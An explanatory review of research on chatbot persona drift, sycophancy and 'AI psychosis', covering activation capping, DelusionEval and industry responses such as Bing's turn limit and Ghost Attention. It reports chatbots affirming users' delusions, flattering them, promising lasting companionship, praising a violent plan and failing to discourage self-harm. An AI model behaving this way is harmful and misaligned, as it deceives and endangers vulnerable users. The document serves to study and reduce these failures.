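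These results suggest that content matters more than length, but the R² figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. An embedding can distinguish a message about coding from a therapy-like one, and models take different positions in those two kinds of conversation, so the high figure may largely reflect differences between topics. The embeddings poorly predicted drift, which is the change within a conversation. This counts against the idea that each emotional message pushes the model a little further, because the kind of message would then predict how far the model moves. But it doesn't rule out a gradual effect of length. Testing for one would require sending the same message after a short history and after a long one.

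### One delusional conversation, run twice

A model can leave its default persona without doing any harm, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether models further from the assistant end of the axis gave more harmful replies. They had models answer an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles, then asked them a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models whose first reply was near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But a system prompt had put the models in their roles, so the result may not apply equally to models that drift away from the assistant end during a conversation.

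One staged conversation is closer to the cases of 2025. The user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and insisted that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen first hedged about its own consciousness, but later told the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. Its position on the axis fell as the conversation escalated. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen said of one of them that "she can't see what you see" and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

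The researchers ran the conversation again with activation capping, which limits how far a model can move away from the assistant. At each token, it changes the activations in a layer according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at that token, τ is the lowest position allowed, and v has a length of 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the model is at 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is at 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds six units of v and brings the model back to 10. The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers. The model's scores barely fell on four tests of general ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence.

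The capped Qwen received the same user messages but didn't reinforce the delusion. It discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Capping had a similar effect in another conversation, with a user who was withdrawing from everyone else. The uncapped Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever", while the capped model gently suggested contact with other people.

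This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, because changing only the model's internal state improved its replies. But the researchers tried this on just a few conversations, which they had chosen as case studies and also used to confirm their choice of settings. Because they replayed fixed user messages, the test also can't show how a user would have reacted to the more cautious replies.

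### Where conversations between models settle

In June 2026, Ko and Geiping published a study of debates between models, with no user to steer the conversation. The debates covered 20 topics and ran for 20 turns each, and the researchers converted the replies into embeddings. Debates between two copies of one model started in a similar region but moved towards an end region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor, whatever the topic. The pattern remained when the copies had no side to defend and when the researchers repeated selected debates.

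They measured how distinct each model's end region was with the score

S = d² / W

where W is the average squared distance of the model's final replies from their own centre, and d² is the average squared distance between those replies and the final replies of the nearest other model. Every model scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separation. But d² already includes the spread of both groups, so S can't fall below 1. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths of the debates, which visibly separate by model, are more convincing than the score.

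The paper also describes an attractor that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, then to symbolic exchanges with a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy echoed its partner's positive tendencies slightly more strongly.

A delusional spiral could develop in the same way if a person took the place of one copy of the model. The attractor study doesn't test this, since it had no vulnerable users and assigned the models opposing sides in its main debates. A person can also break the pattern in ways a copy may not, as Brooks did when he took his discovery to another chatbot.

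### The same message after a longer history

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came close to isolating the effect of conversation length. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users in the earlier chat-log study. After each user message, the model under test wrote a reply, which another model scored using 16 of that study's codes. The conversation then continued with the original chatbot's reply instead, so every model replied to the same history.

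The researchers then put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of these stretches. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the tested model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history might do this simply because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often the earlier replies had shown that behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. The same increase made the model discourage harm less often, by about 4 points. Sycophancy and facilitation of harm did not clearly change.

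Length therefore seems to have an effect beyond the imitation of earlier lapses, but the extra messages also came from conversations that had gone wrong. They may have contained delusional claims and personal disclosures from the user, which the researchers didn't control for. Adding the same number of messages about a neutral topic such as cooking would test length more cleanly.

A longer conversation history doesn't make every model worse. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. In a 116-message conversation, GPT-5 went along with the belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness. The team then tested five models with the same 12 messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 messages or all of it. In one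 test message, Lee proposes to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no history but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its score didn't change significantly.

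Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer with more conversation history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after the first 50 messages. With no history, it sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphors, but the earlier messages contained evidence that he was unwell. Claude often admitted that it had helped build the delusion and urged Lee to contact someone he knew. In a few replies to the full conversation, however, it accepted parts of the belief, and in one it told him, "Our resonance is real."

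Nicholls and colleagues conclude that a long history shows whether a model adopts the user's worldview or treats the conversation as evidence about the user. They don't attribute the changes to length alone, because the later messages were also more extreme. Their results come from a single conversation, and they generated only one reply for each combination of model, history and test message.

Repeating one claim lengthens a conversation without adding much new content. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that did this with seven models, using false claims such as "a square has five sides". Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the claim. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, which looks more like instability than steady drift. But a model can check a claim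 about squares against what it learned in training, while a user's account of their own experiences is harder to check that way.

### The same length with and without a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) fixed the conversation length at 16 rounds and varied the content. They created 30 user characters based on 40 reported cases and had a Qwen model play them. Each character became more distressed and, in the last four rounds, talked about self-harm or harming others. Each conversation had two matching versions, one in which the character was only distressed and one in which the character also held a delusion, for example that the chatbot was sentient.

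Some models were much less likely to direct users to help when the users were deluded as well as distressed. In the last four rounds, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of replies to those who were also deluded. Two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B, also intervened less when there was a delusion. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more, though Llama 3.3 still confirmed the false belief to some degree in 41% of its replies, compared with under 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

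The small models did notice the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, models recognised moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the final rounds with a delusion, compared with 94% to 100% without one. Rating the distress first reduced harmful replies overall, but not when the user was deluded. Telling models to check for a delusion and plan a suitable response made them confirm it less often, although some models were poor at spotting delusions.

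The speed at which distress increased made no measurable difference, but how long a model had gone along with the user's premises did. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of such replies were associated with fewer interventions (r = −0.44), while in the others they were associated with slightly more (r = 0.26). Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that each unchallenged premise makes it harder to intervene later. If they are right, a longer conversation does damage by giving a model more opportunities to accept false premises, but does little if the model challenges them or the user doesn't offer any.

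### Critical in isolation, agreeable in conversation

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, reported a small experiment from November 2026 in which simulated users made delusional claims to Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. These models also affirmed claims in conversation that they criticised correctly when Luthra presented the claims separately, so an inability to recognise the flaws can't explain their agreement.

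Luthra also tried to correct the models mid-conversation by telling them to be honest, telling them they had made the user more confident, or having them assess their own behaviour. After each correction, the models explicitly disagreed with the user, but they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of conversation.

Luthra favors the explanation that a short correction can't outweigh all the model's earlier agreement, but the experiment didn't test this. It fits Robinette and colleagues' finding that models imitate their own lapses. But the relapse also fits Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the latest user message matters most, since a correction would then lose its effect as soon as the user changed the subject back. Deleting the model's earlier agreement from the transcript, while keeping the user's messages, would help decide between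 the two explanations.

The contrast between isolation and conversation doesn't settle the question either, because a claim presented alone may look like something to evaluate, while the same claim in a conversation comes from someone who expects a friendly answer. The model was also more critical in six tests where an AI agent made the claims instead of a human, so its response may depend on who appears to be speaking.

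Luthra ran most of the interventions on a single model, which appears in the summary as both Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, and relied on the model's own reports for the self-assessments. Removing emotional content from the conversation had no clear effect, although Lu and colleagues identified emotional disclosure as one trigger of drift. This result comes from one model and a small sample, so it is too weak to contradict theirs.

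### Simulated users and real products

Measuring a model's position on the Assistant Axis requires access to its activations, so Lu and colleagues could test only open models. They acknowledge that none was a frontier model, and they switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering. The experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were based only on the models' replies, so they can't show whether these models are safer because they stay closer to the default assistant or for some other reason, such as training on similar conversations.

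A language model playing a vulnerable user can be more consistent or more theatrical than a person. Lu and colleagues used three models as users to reduce the influence of any one model's tendencies, but they call for a study with people. *DelusionEval* replays messages from real users, but those users can't respond to the new replies. Someone whose chatbot questioned a delusion might have calmed down, argued or switched to a more agreeable product.

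Most of these tests also reach models through an API instead of the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to Nicholls and colleagues, its results differed between the API and the app, and one model's safety behaviour reversed when retested two months later.

*DelusionEval* shows how much test results can differ from real conversations. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the replies the researchers scored. When GPT-4o answered the same messages in the test, the figure was 50.3%. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful stretches of conversation. But Moore and colleagues suspect that the test also lacked things that had influenced the original replies, such as ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other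 conversations, and may therefore underestimate how often some real chatbots behave this way.

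## How closely the early studies matched the harms

Set beside the 2025 cases, the early drift studies match them in part on two points and poorly on the rest.

| | Early drift studies | 2025 cases | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change over time | Chatbots obeyed their system prompts less after a few rounds | Chatbots became more flattering, and some safeguards failed late in long chats | Partial |
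| Influence of the partner | Chatbots picked up the other speaker's rules and word choices | Chatbots took up users' theories | Partial |
| Length | Eight rounds, or 36 set themes | Days to months | Weak |
| Partner | Usually a copy of the same model | A person, sometimes ill or in distress | None |
| Behaviour | Rules in a system prompt, questionnaire answers, writing style | Agreement with false beliefs, responses to a crisis | None |
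| Danger | Jailbreaks, false statements, poor usability | Delusions, dependence, deaths | None |

The large gap in length may matter less than it seems. Half the conversations in the logs of 19 harmed users lasted about seven rounds or fewer, and Claude and Gemini went along with Brooks's story after fewer than 20 messages of it. But these facts also weaken the first match. If a few rounds of an accepted delusion are enough, the length of Brooks's conversation may explain less than its content does.

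The early findings on how a conversation partner influences a chatbot match the harms more closely, but they concern the chatbot's manner rather than its opinions. A chatbot can copy a user's excitement and still tell him that his mathematics is wrong. The 2024 study of group discussions by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney came closer because copies of GPT-3.5 changed their opinions, but the pressure came from a majority rather than one persistent person.

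The simulated users in the drift tests also had nothing at stake. They were copies of LLaMA, opening with lines on topics such as celebrity culture, and had no beliefs that could harden over the following weeks. Psychiatrists use "drift" for that kind of change in a person. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes cases that begin with everyday use and continue with "epistemic drift", in which a chatbot affirms and amplifies a person's unusual beliefs. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) proposes "existential drift", a gradual change in someone's sense of what is real and shared with others, which need not involve a delusion. A user could drift a long way in either sense while talking to a chatbot that agreed as readily on the first day as on the last.

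The mismatch in behaviour is the most serious. Attention decay explains how a chatbot could lose an instruction given at the top of the conversation, such as "Always reply in French", but chatbots also learn through training to question a delusion or point to a hotline. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues offered a broader explanation, that instruction drift comes fundamentally from a mismatch between training on text continuation or single-round feedback and use in open-ended dialogue. That could also apply to safety behaviour. A model that learned caution mostly from single replies has had little practice at being cautious in round 200, which would fit OpenAI's later admission that safety training can weaken in long exchanges. But Li and colleagues didn't compare models with different training, so this explanation is a conjecture.

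### Stability is not safety

A chatbot scores well on a drift test by staying the same, whatever it was like at the start. Suppose a system prompt tells a companion chatbot to be a devoted girlfriend who admires everything the user does, and a short program scores each reply for affection. A chatbot that stayed in character for a thousand rounds would score close to 1 in every one, even if the user described a plan to hurt someone in one of them.

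In a similar case in 2021, before any of the drift studies, Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. Nielsen and Osler recount that his "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app, had called his plan "very wise" and said it was impressed that he was an assassin. They also quote the final exchange between Sewell Setzer and a Character.AI chatbot, which told him to "please come home". Both replies fit the role of a loving partner, so drift isn't needed to explain them. Nobody measured the two personas over time, however, so they may have drifted in other ways.

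Drift can also be an improvement. When Nicholls and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a longer history of a delusional conversation, its replies became much safer, because the history showed that the user was unwell. A test that measured only the consistency of the model's behaviour would score this change as a fault.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, saw the same problem in their own measure, which tracks how much accuracy a model loses when a user questions its answers. They pointed out that a model trained never to change an answer would get a perfect score, but they called such a model "stubborn" and thought real users would probably not want it.

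Stability is arguably worth having when the starting character is safe. The activation-capping experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this, since holding Qwen near its default assistant persona stopped it from reinforcing a delusion. But that experiment measured distance from one character, which the researchers had reason to think was fairly safe. On the 2024 benchmark, by contrast, a model earned the same credit for obeying an order to insult the user as for obeying an order to be kind.

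The early drift tests are easier to defend as a lesson about method, because they gave developers a reason to examine more than a chatbot's first reply. Later results support that lesson. Nicholls and colleagues would have judged GPT-4o fairly safe if they had tested it only without a conversation history.

A safety team couldn't tell from a decline in French which other behaviours to test, or with what kind of user. Choi and colleagues, who ran much longer conversations than Li and colleagues did, wrote that the loss of a persona could lead to "usability issues". A developer who read that in December 2024 would have had a reason, though hardly an urgent one, to test long conversations.

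### A psychiatrist's speculation in 2023

The clearest early warning came from a psychiatrist, Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* about what chatbots might do to people prone to psychosis. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard argued that talking to something that seems alive but that you know is a machine creates a "cognitive dissonance" that could set off psychosis in such people, especially when the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He also thought that the mysterious inner workings of chatbots left room for paranoia.

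He had no verified cases, so he invented hypothetical ones. In one, a person believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. In another, a person believes that they and ChatGPT have worked out a plan to save the planet's climate. The second closely resembles what Brooks came to believe. The two scenarios also fit the wider pattern reasonably well. Au Yeung and colleagues write that the delusions in the known cases are more often grandiose, though some are paranoid.

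Østergaard's explanation has held up less well than his prediction. Uncertainty about whether the chatbot is alive could help to explain why some users came to believe in a sentient AI. It explains Brooks's case poorly, because his central belief was about mathematics, and a chatbot sustained it by repeatedly telling him he was right. In *Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial, Østergaard writes that his concern in 2023 was "merely based on speculation". He now considers sycophancy the likely cause. A user mentions a slightly improbable idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user's thinking may get out of control as such exchanges repeat. Dolan's summary suggests that the 2023 argument already included confirmation, but Østergaard attributes the sycophancy explanation to his own 2025 work.

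Neither version involves drift in the chatbot. To illustrate the editorial, Østergaard opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic (mildly manic). By its third reply, the chatbot was praising his "dedication and resilience", and it later wrote an enthusiastic pitch for a cryptocurrency guided by the planets. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could see the problem, it described the risk accurately. This was one conversation, and Østergaard acknowledges that he may have steered the chatbot, but it suggests that the flattery didn't require a long conversation.

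Clinical evidence is growing but still thin. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found several whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, mainly by making delusions worse. Futurism adds that 181 notes mentioned chatbots and that the pattern was clearest with intensive, prolonged use. However, clinicians record only what they think is worth writing down, and people may also use chatbots more as their illness gets worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a single patient who asked a chatbot to help him make sense of a psychedelic experience. It interpreted his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The title attributes the psychosis to a substance, so the chatbot can at most have contributed to it.

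Østergaard himself told Aarhus University that he is "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

### Early research on sycophancy

Two months after Østergaard's first editorial, Sharma, Tong and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, published evidence of sycophancy, the tendency he would later blame. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It credits Ajeya Cotra with raising the concern in 2021 and Ethan Perez and others with demonstrating the problem in 2022, mostly in artificial tests where users stated their views.

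The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying "I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These effects appeared within one to three user messages.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. To train an assistant, developers commonly show people two replies and ask which is better, then train a second program, a preference model, to predict their choices. The assistant learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. The researchers took 15,000 such pairs and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted the equation

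P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they have it equally. Each α is the weight that people's choices give to that feature, and σ converts the sum to a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Each feature's effect was small, and even the strongest could only shift an even choice to about 56 to 44. But training pushes a model towards higher-scoring replies over a great many examples, so a small bias in the data can become a consistent tendency in the model.

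People also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal. The preference model for Claude 2 rated a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic reply in 45% of cases. Sycophancy was already present when Claude 2 began training with this preference model, and some kinds increased during that training, so human feedback was one cause among several.

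In November 2023 Laban and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, tested how ten models responded to doubt. A model answered a question, a simulated user challenged the answer, and the model kept or changed it. Over 67,640 short conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. GPT-4 changed about 13% of its answers and Claude 1.3 about 62%. The models changed more than twice as many answers when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" as when the user said "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

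Neither group mentioned delusions or mental illness, and neither tested a long conversation. Their results also fit Brooks's transcript imperfectly. A model that backs down when challenged should have done so when he questioned the discovery, but ChatGPT kept defending it. Brooks may have been asking for reassurance, in which case defending the discovery was a way of pleasing him. Or ChatGPT may have been imitating its own earlier replies, as the models in later experiments did. Under the first explanation, its behavior would still be sycophancy, but the "Are you sure?" test couldn't detect it, because in that test the model pleases the user by backing down.

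Users also have little reason to complain about sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites later experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore make the problem worse without noticing.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

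In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it for sycophancy. Dolan reports that critics had called the updated chatbot "overly sycophantic". The update offers an explanation for the 2025 cases that doesn't involve drift. If it made ChatGPT more flattering, users would have met more flattery from their first message, and more delusional spirals could have followed even if no chatbot changed during a conversation.

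The timing gives this explanation some support. Several of the best-known cases date from that spring, and monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. But readers may have been following news coverage, which can surge without the problem getting worse.

The update can't account for all the cases. Chail and Setzer used other companies' products, years or months earlier. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, and ChatGPT was flattering him by the end of that day. In the newspaper's test, models from Anthropic and Google answered Brooks's messages in much the same way, which also suggests that the fault wasn't limited to one version of GPT-4o. Sycophancy in general is still a good candidate for the cause of the spirals, and the April version looks more like an extreme case of it than their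 origin.

Both explanations could be true. Training may determine how readily a model agrees, and a long conversation may then give it more to agree with. This fits the results for GPT-4o, whose replies became riskier with a longer history, and for GPT-5.2, which was trained differently and became safer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the withdrawn version and its predecessor the same messages, once with no history and once after a long delusional exchange. If the withdrawn version were more sycophantic by the same margin both times, its added sycophancy would not depend on the length of the conversation.

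### Which warning came closest

Østergaard's editorial was the best prediction among these works. He named the harm, the people most at risk and the type of belief nearly two years before the wave of press reports. This calls for some caution, because people published many worries about chatbots in 2023 and it is easy to pick out the one that came true. But his was specific enough that it could have turned out wrong.

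The research on sycophancy came closest to the mechanism of the harms, because sycophancy is the chatbot property clinicians usually name when they try to explain the cases. Au Yeung and colleagues combine it with chatbots' human-like manner, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, with false statements by the chatbot and the user's own vulnerabilities. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), whose authors include psychiatrists who had seen similar patients in British clinics, describes a feedback loop between the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases. None of these accounts requires instruction drift.

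In *DelusionEval*, longer conversation histories made models more likely to show delusional behaviour but had no clear effect on their sycophancy. Something other than sycophancy must therefore get worse as such conversations continue, and tests that stop after three user messages could not have found it. The drift studies did at least examine longer conversations. They probably came closest to a mechanism when they found that a chatbot takes on its partner's instructions, but Li and colleagues demonstrated this with rules and moods, not beliefs.

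None of this early work measured how the chatbots affected users. Mehta and colleagues point out that a reply that seems to encourage a delusion isn't proof that the user ended up more deluded than a different reply would have left them, especially since flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. This limitation applies to sycophancy tests as much as to drift tests. Sharma and colleagues showed that chatbots side with users who are wrong, but only the delusion cases suggested how much that could matter to someone who was losing touch with reality.

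The drift studies foreshadowed the delusion cases most clearly in the weakest sense of the word, by giving developers a reason to test long conversations. The sycophancy researchers had identified a behaviour to look for but tested it only in brief exchanges. Li and colleagues had a way to repeat the same question as a conversation went on. By February 2024, developers could have combined the two by replacing their question, "What do you do in London as a tourist?", with a false belief that mattered to the user.

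## What developers knew, said and cited

By February 2024, when Li and colleagues released their drift test, at least two large developers had written publicly about chatbots that go wrong as a conversation continues. Researchers at Meta had measured one such failure in 2021, and Microsoft had limited the length of its chatbot's conversations because of another in 2023. It is much harder to establish whether developers knew of the drift studies, since companies say little publicly about what their staff read.

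### Mistaken identity at Meta

In *Am I Me or You?* (2021), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues studied chatbots that confused themselves with their conversation partner. All four worked at Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta. They trained the company's chatbot BlenderBot on about 8,500 dialogues from a fantasy role-playing game, in which each speaker plays a character such as a thief or a mermaid. People then held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked every reply in which it mistook its own identity. One version, playing a guest, told a thief, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

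| Speaker | Replies with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human player | 1.3% | about 5% |
| BlenderBot, reading only the last 128 tokens | 6.5% | 35% |
| BlenderBot, reading the whole conversation | 7.4% | 38% |
| The same, with extra attention to its character | 4.0% | 24% |
| 128-token version, with extra attention and a program that picks the best of several replies | 2.2% | 15% |

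The 128-token version could lose its own character description as the conversation grew. But lost text can't be the main cause of the mistakes, because the version that could read everything did slightly worse. The researchers reduced the mistakes by adding a step in which the model attends again to details such as its character's name and description, an idea borrowed from earlier work on chatbots that consult documents. When they later mapped attention for one example reply, the model with this step concentrated on the characters' names, while the model without it gave them almost no weight.

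Shuster and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether each reply fitted the character, and tracked its score through the conversation. For the 128-token version, the score fell sharply after the first couple of turns, but with the extra attention step it stayed close to the human level. The human players' scores fell gradually too, so a decline on this measure doesn't always mean the speaker has lost the character.

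Two of the main findings of 2024 resemble these earlier results. Li and colleagues were surprised when a chatbot talking with a copy of the same model took on its partner's instructions, but Meta's researchers had already counted chatbots taking on their partner's role in conversations with people. Both groups also found that more attention to the assigned persona helped. Neither tested whether a chatbot takes on its partner's beliefs.

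### Bing's five-round limit

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. It ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released publicly. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes the chatbot claiming to be sentient and angrily ending chats after users questioned its answers.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with its intended tone. Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company thought most people wouldn't encounter the second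 problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Some chats, it noted, had lasted two hours. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said that it hadn't "entirely envision[ed]" people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five rounds per session and 50 per day. After the fifth round, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text so that the model "won't get confused". The company expected little inconvenience, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five rounds and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

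A limit like this works whatever the cause of the problem, because clearing the text removes the chatbot's earlier lapses, the traces of the user's mood and the material that competes with the system prompt. The limit would have prevented Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which averaged about 240 exchanges a day. It would have done less for the 19 users in the chat-log study, because half of their conversations lasted about seven rounds or fewer and some users carried a chatbot's persona from one chat to the next. It also makes long tasks impossible, even harmless ones.

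In April 2023 Microsoft described the limit again in a longer safety document, *The new Bing* (2023), under the heading "Limiting conversational drift". Microsoft was therefore using the word "drift" for this problem ten months before Li and colleagues published. It meant replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or in the wrong tone, which is closer to drift from a default persona than to disobeying a particular instruction.

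The same document describes an early use of simulated users. Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a chatbot then played a hypothetical user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines that the experts refined until its labels agreed well with those of people. In 2026, researchers also used a simulated user and a model judge to test how chatbots respond to delusions. Microsoft listed jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported by the search results as examples of what it measured. The method could also have tested whether Bing agreed with a user's false beliefs if someone had first thought of that as a harm.

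### Ghost Attention

In July 2023 Meta released the Llama 2 models. The paper that describes them, *Llama 2* (2023), by Hugo Touvron and others, reports that early chat versions tended to forget an initial instruction after a few turns. The team's remedy, Ghost Attention, changes the training data in three steps:

1. They took an existing dialogue and added an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every user message.
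2. They had the latest version of the model write replies to these messages. With the instruction in front of it each time, the model had little opportunity to forget.
3. They deleted the instruction from every message except the first, and trained the model to give the same replies anyway.

The team trained the model only on the last reply in the dialogue, because earlier replies might not have followed the instruction. The model learns to behave as if the user were repeating the instruction, which appears only once. This has the effect of the reminders that Li and colleagues later tested, but takes up no space in the context window.

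The training instructions concerned hobbies, languages and public figures, sometimes in combination. Testers gave the model a hobby or a public figure's identity in the first message, then asked it direct questions such as "What is your name?" Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, but only 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With it, the model answered correctly every time up to turn 20, where the test ended. The team also published examples in which the model kept answering only in haiku as instructed, although the training had not included that kind of instruction.

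Meta's researchers had also linked the problem to attention, seven months before Li and colleagues proposed their attention-decay hypothesis. They mapped the network's highest attention weights during a conversation that began with "Act as Oscar Wilde". With Ghost Attention, the model kept giving that instruction substantial weight for more of the dialogue than without it.

Li and colleagues then found drift within eight rounds in LLaMA2-chat-70B, a released model from the same family. Meta had reported a perfect score over 20 turns, but the two tests asked for different things. The question "What is your name?" points the model directly to its instruction, and models can often repeat an instruction that they have stopped following. Li and colleagues chose some of their probe questions to try to make the model break its instruction, such as asking a chatbot told to be joyful to describe its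 most disappointing experience. Their instructions were also more varied than the hobbies and public figures in Meta's test.

Ghost Attention may still have reduced the drift considerably. Li and colleagues had no version of the 70B model without it, so their result shows only that some drift remained. They cite the Llama 2 paper for the model's input format but don't discuss Ghost Attention. A developer who had seen only Meta's figures could reasonably have concluded that training had solved the problem.

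### A grant and an early concern at OpenAI

The clearest connection between the 2024 drift test and OpenAI is financial. Li and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and a Harvard fellowship supported Kenneth Li, the first author. At least some people at OpenAI therefore had reason to know of his work.

The grant doesn't show that anyone responsible for ChatGPT read the result. Funders normally decide from a proposal, before there are any results, and the acknowledgement lists the money as support for Li rather than for this particular study. The people who fund research at a company can also have little contact with those who test its products.

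Six months later, OpenAI itself raised a related concern in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for the model that most of the 19 harmed users later talked to. Its section on emotional reliance describes early tests in which some users wrote to the model as if they shared a bond with it, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases apparently harmless, but wrote that they called for more study of how such effects might appear "over longer periods of time". It added that a model with a longer context and a memory for personal details could be compelling to use and could also create dependence, and said it intended to study the matter further.

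OpenAI's concern about what prolonged use might do to people came much closer to the harms of 2025 than anything in the drift studies. Li and colleagues were worried about the model's obedience to its instructions. In the same section, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice might lead people to trust false statements too much. It didn't connect the two concerns to describe what later made the news, a person coming to believe something false through a long relationship with a chatbot.

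The card also shows that more than 100 outside testers tried the model in four phases, and that the last three phases included conversations of several rounds, not just single replies. But exploratory testing like this can miss a change that takes days to develop.

### What OpenAI said in 2025

OpenAI published two posts in the week after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of the chatbot changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

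According to that account, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. Its researchers were working on emotional reliance and on "mirroring", a chatbot's tendency to reflect its user, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

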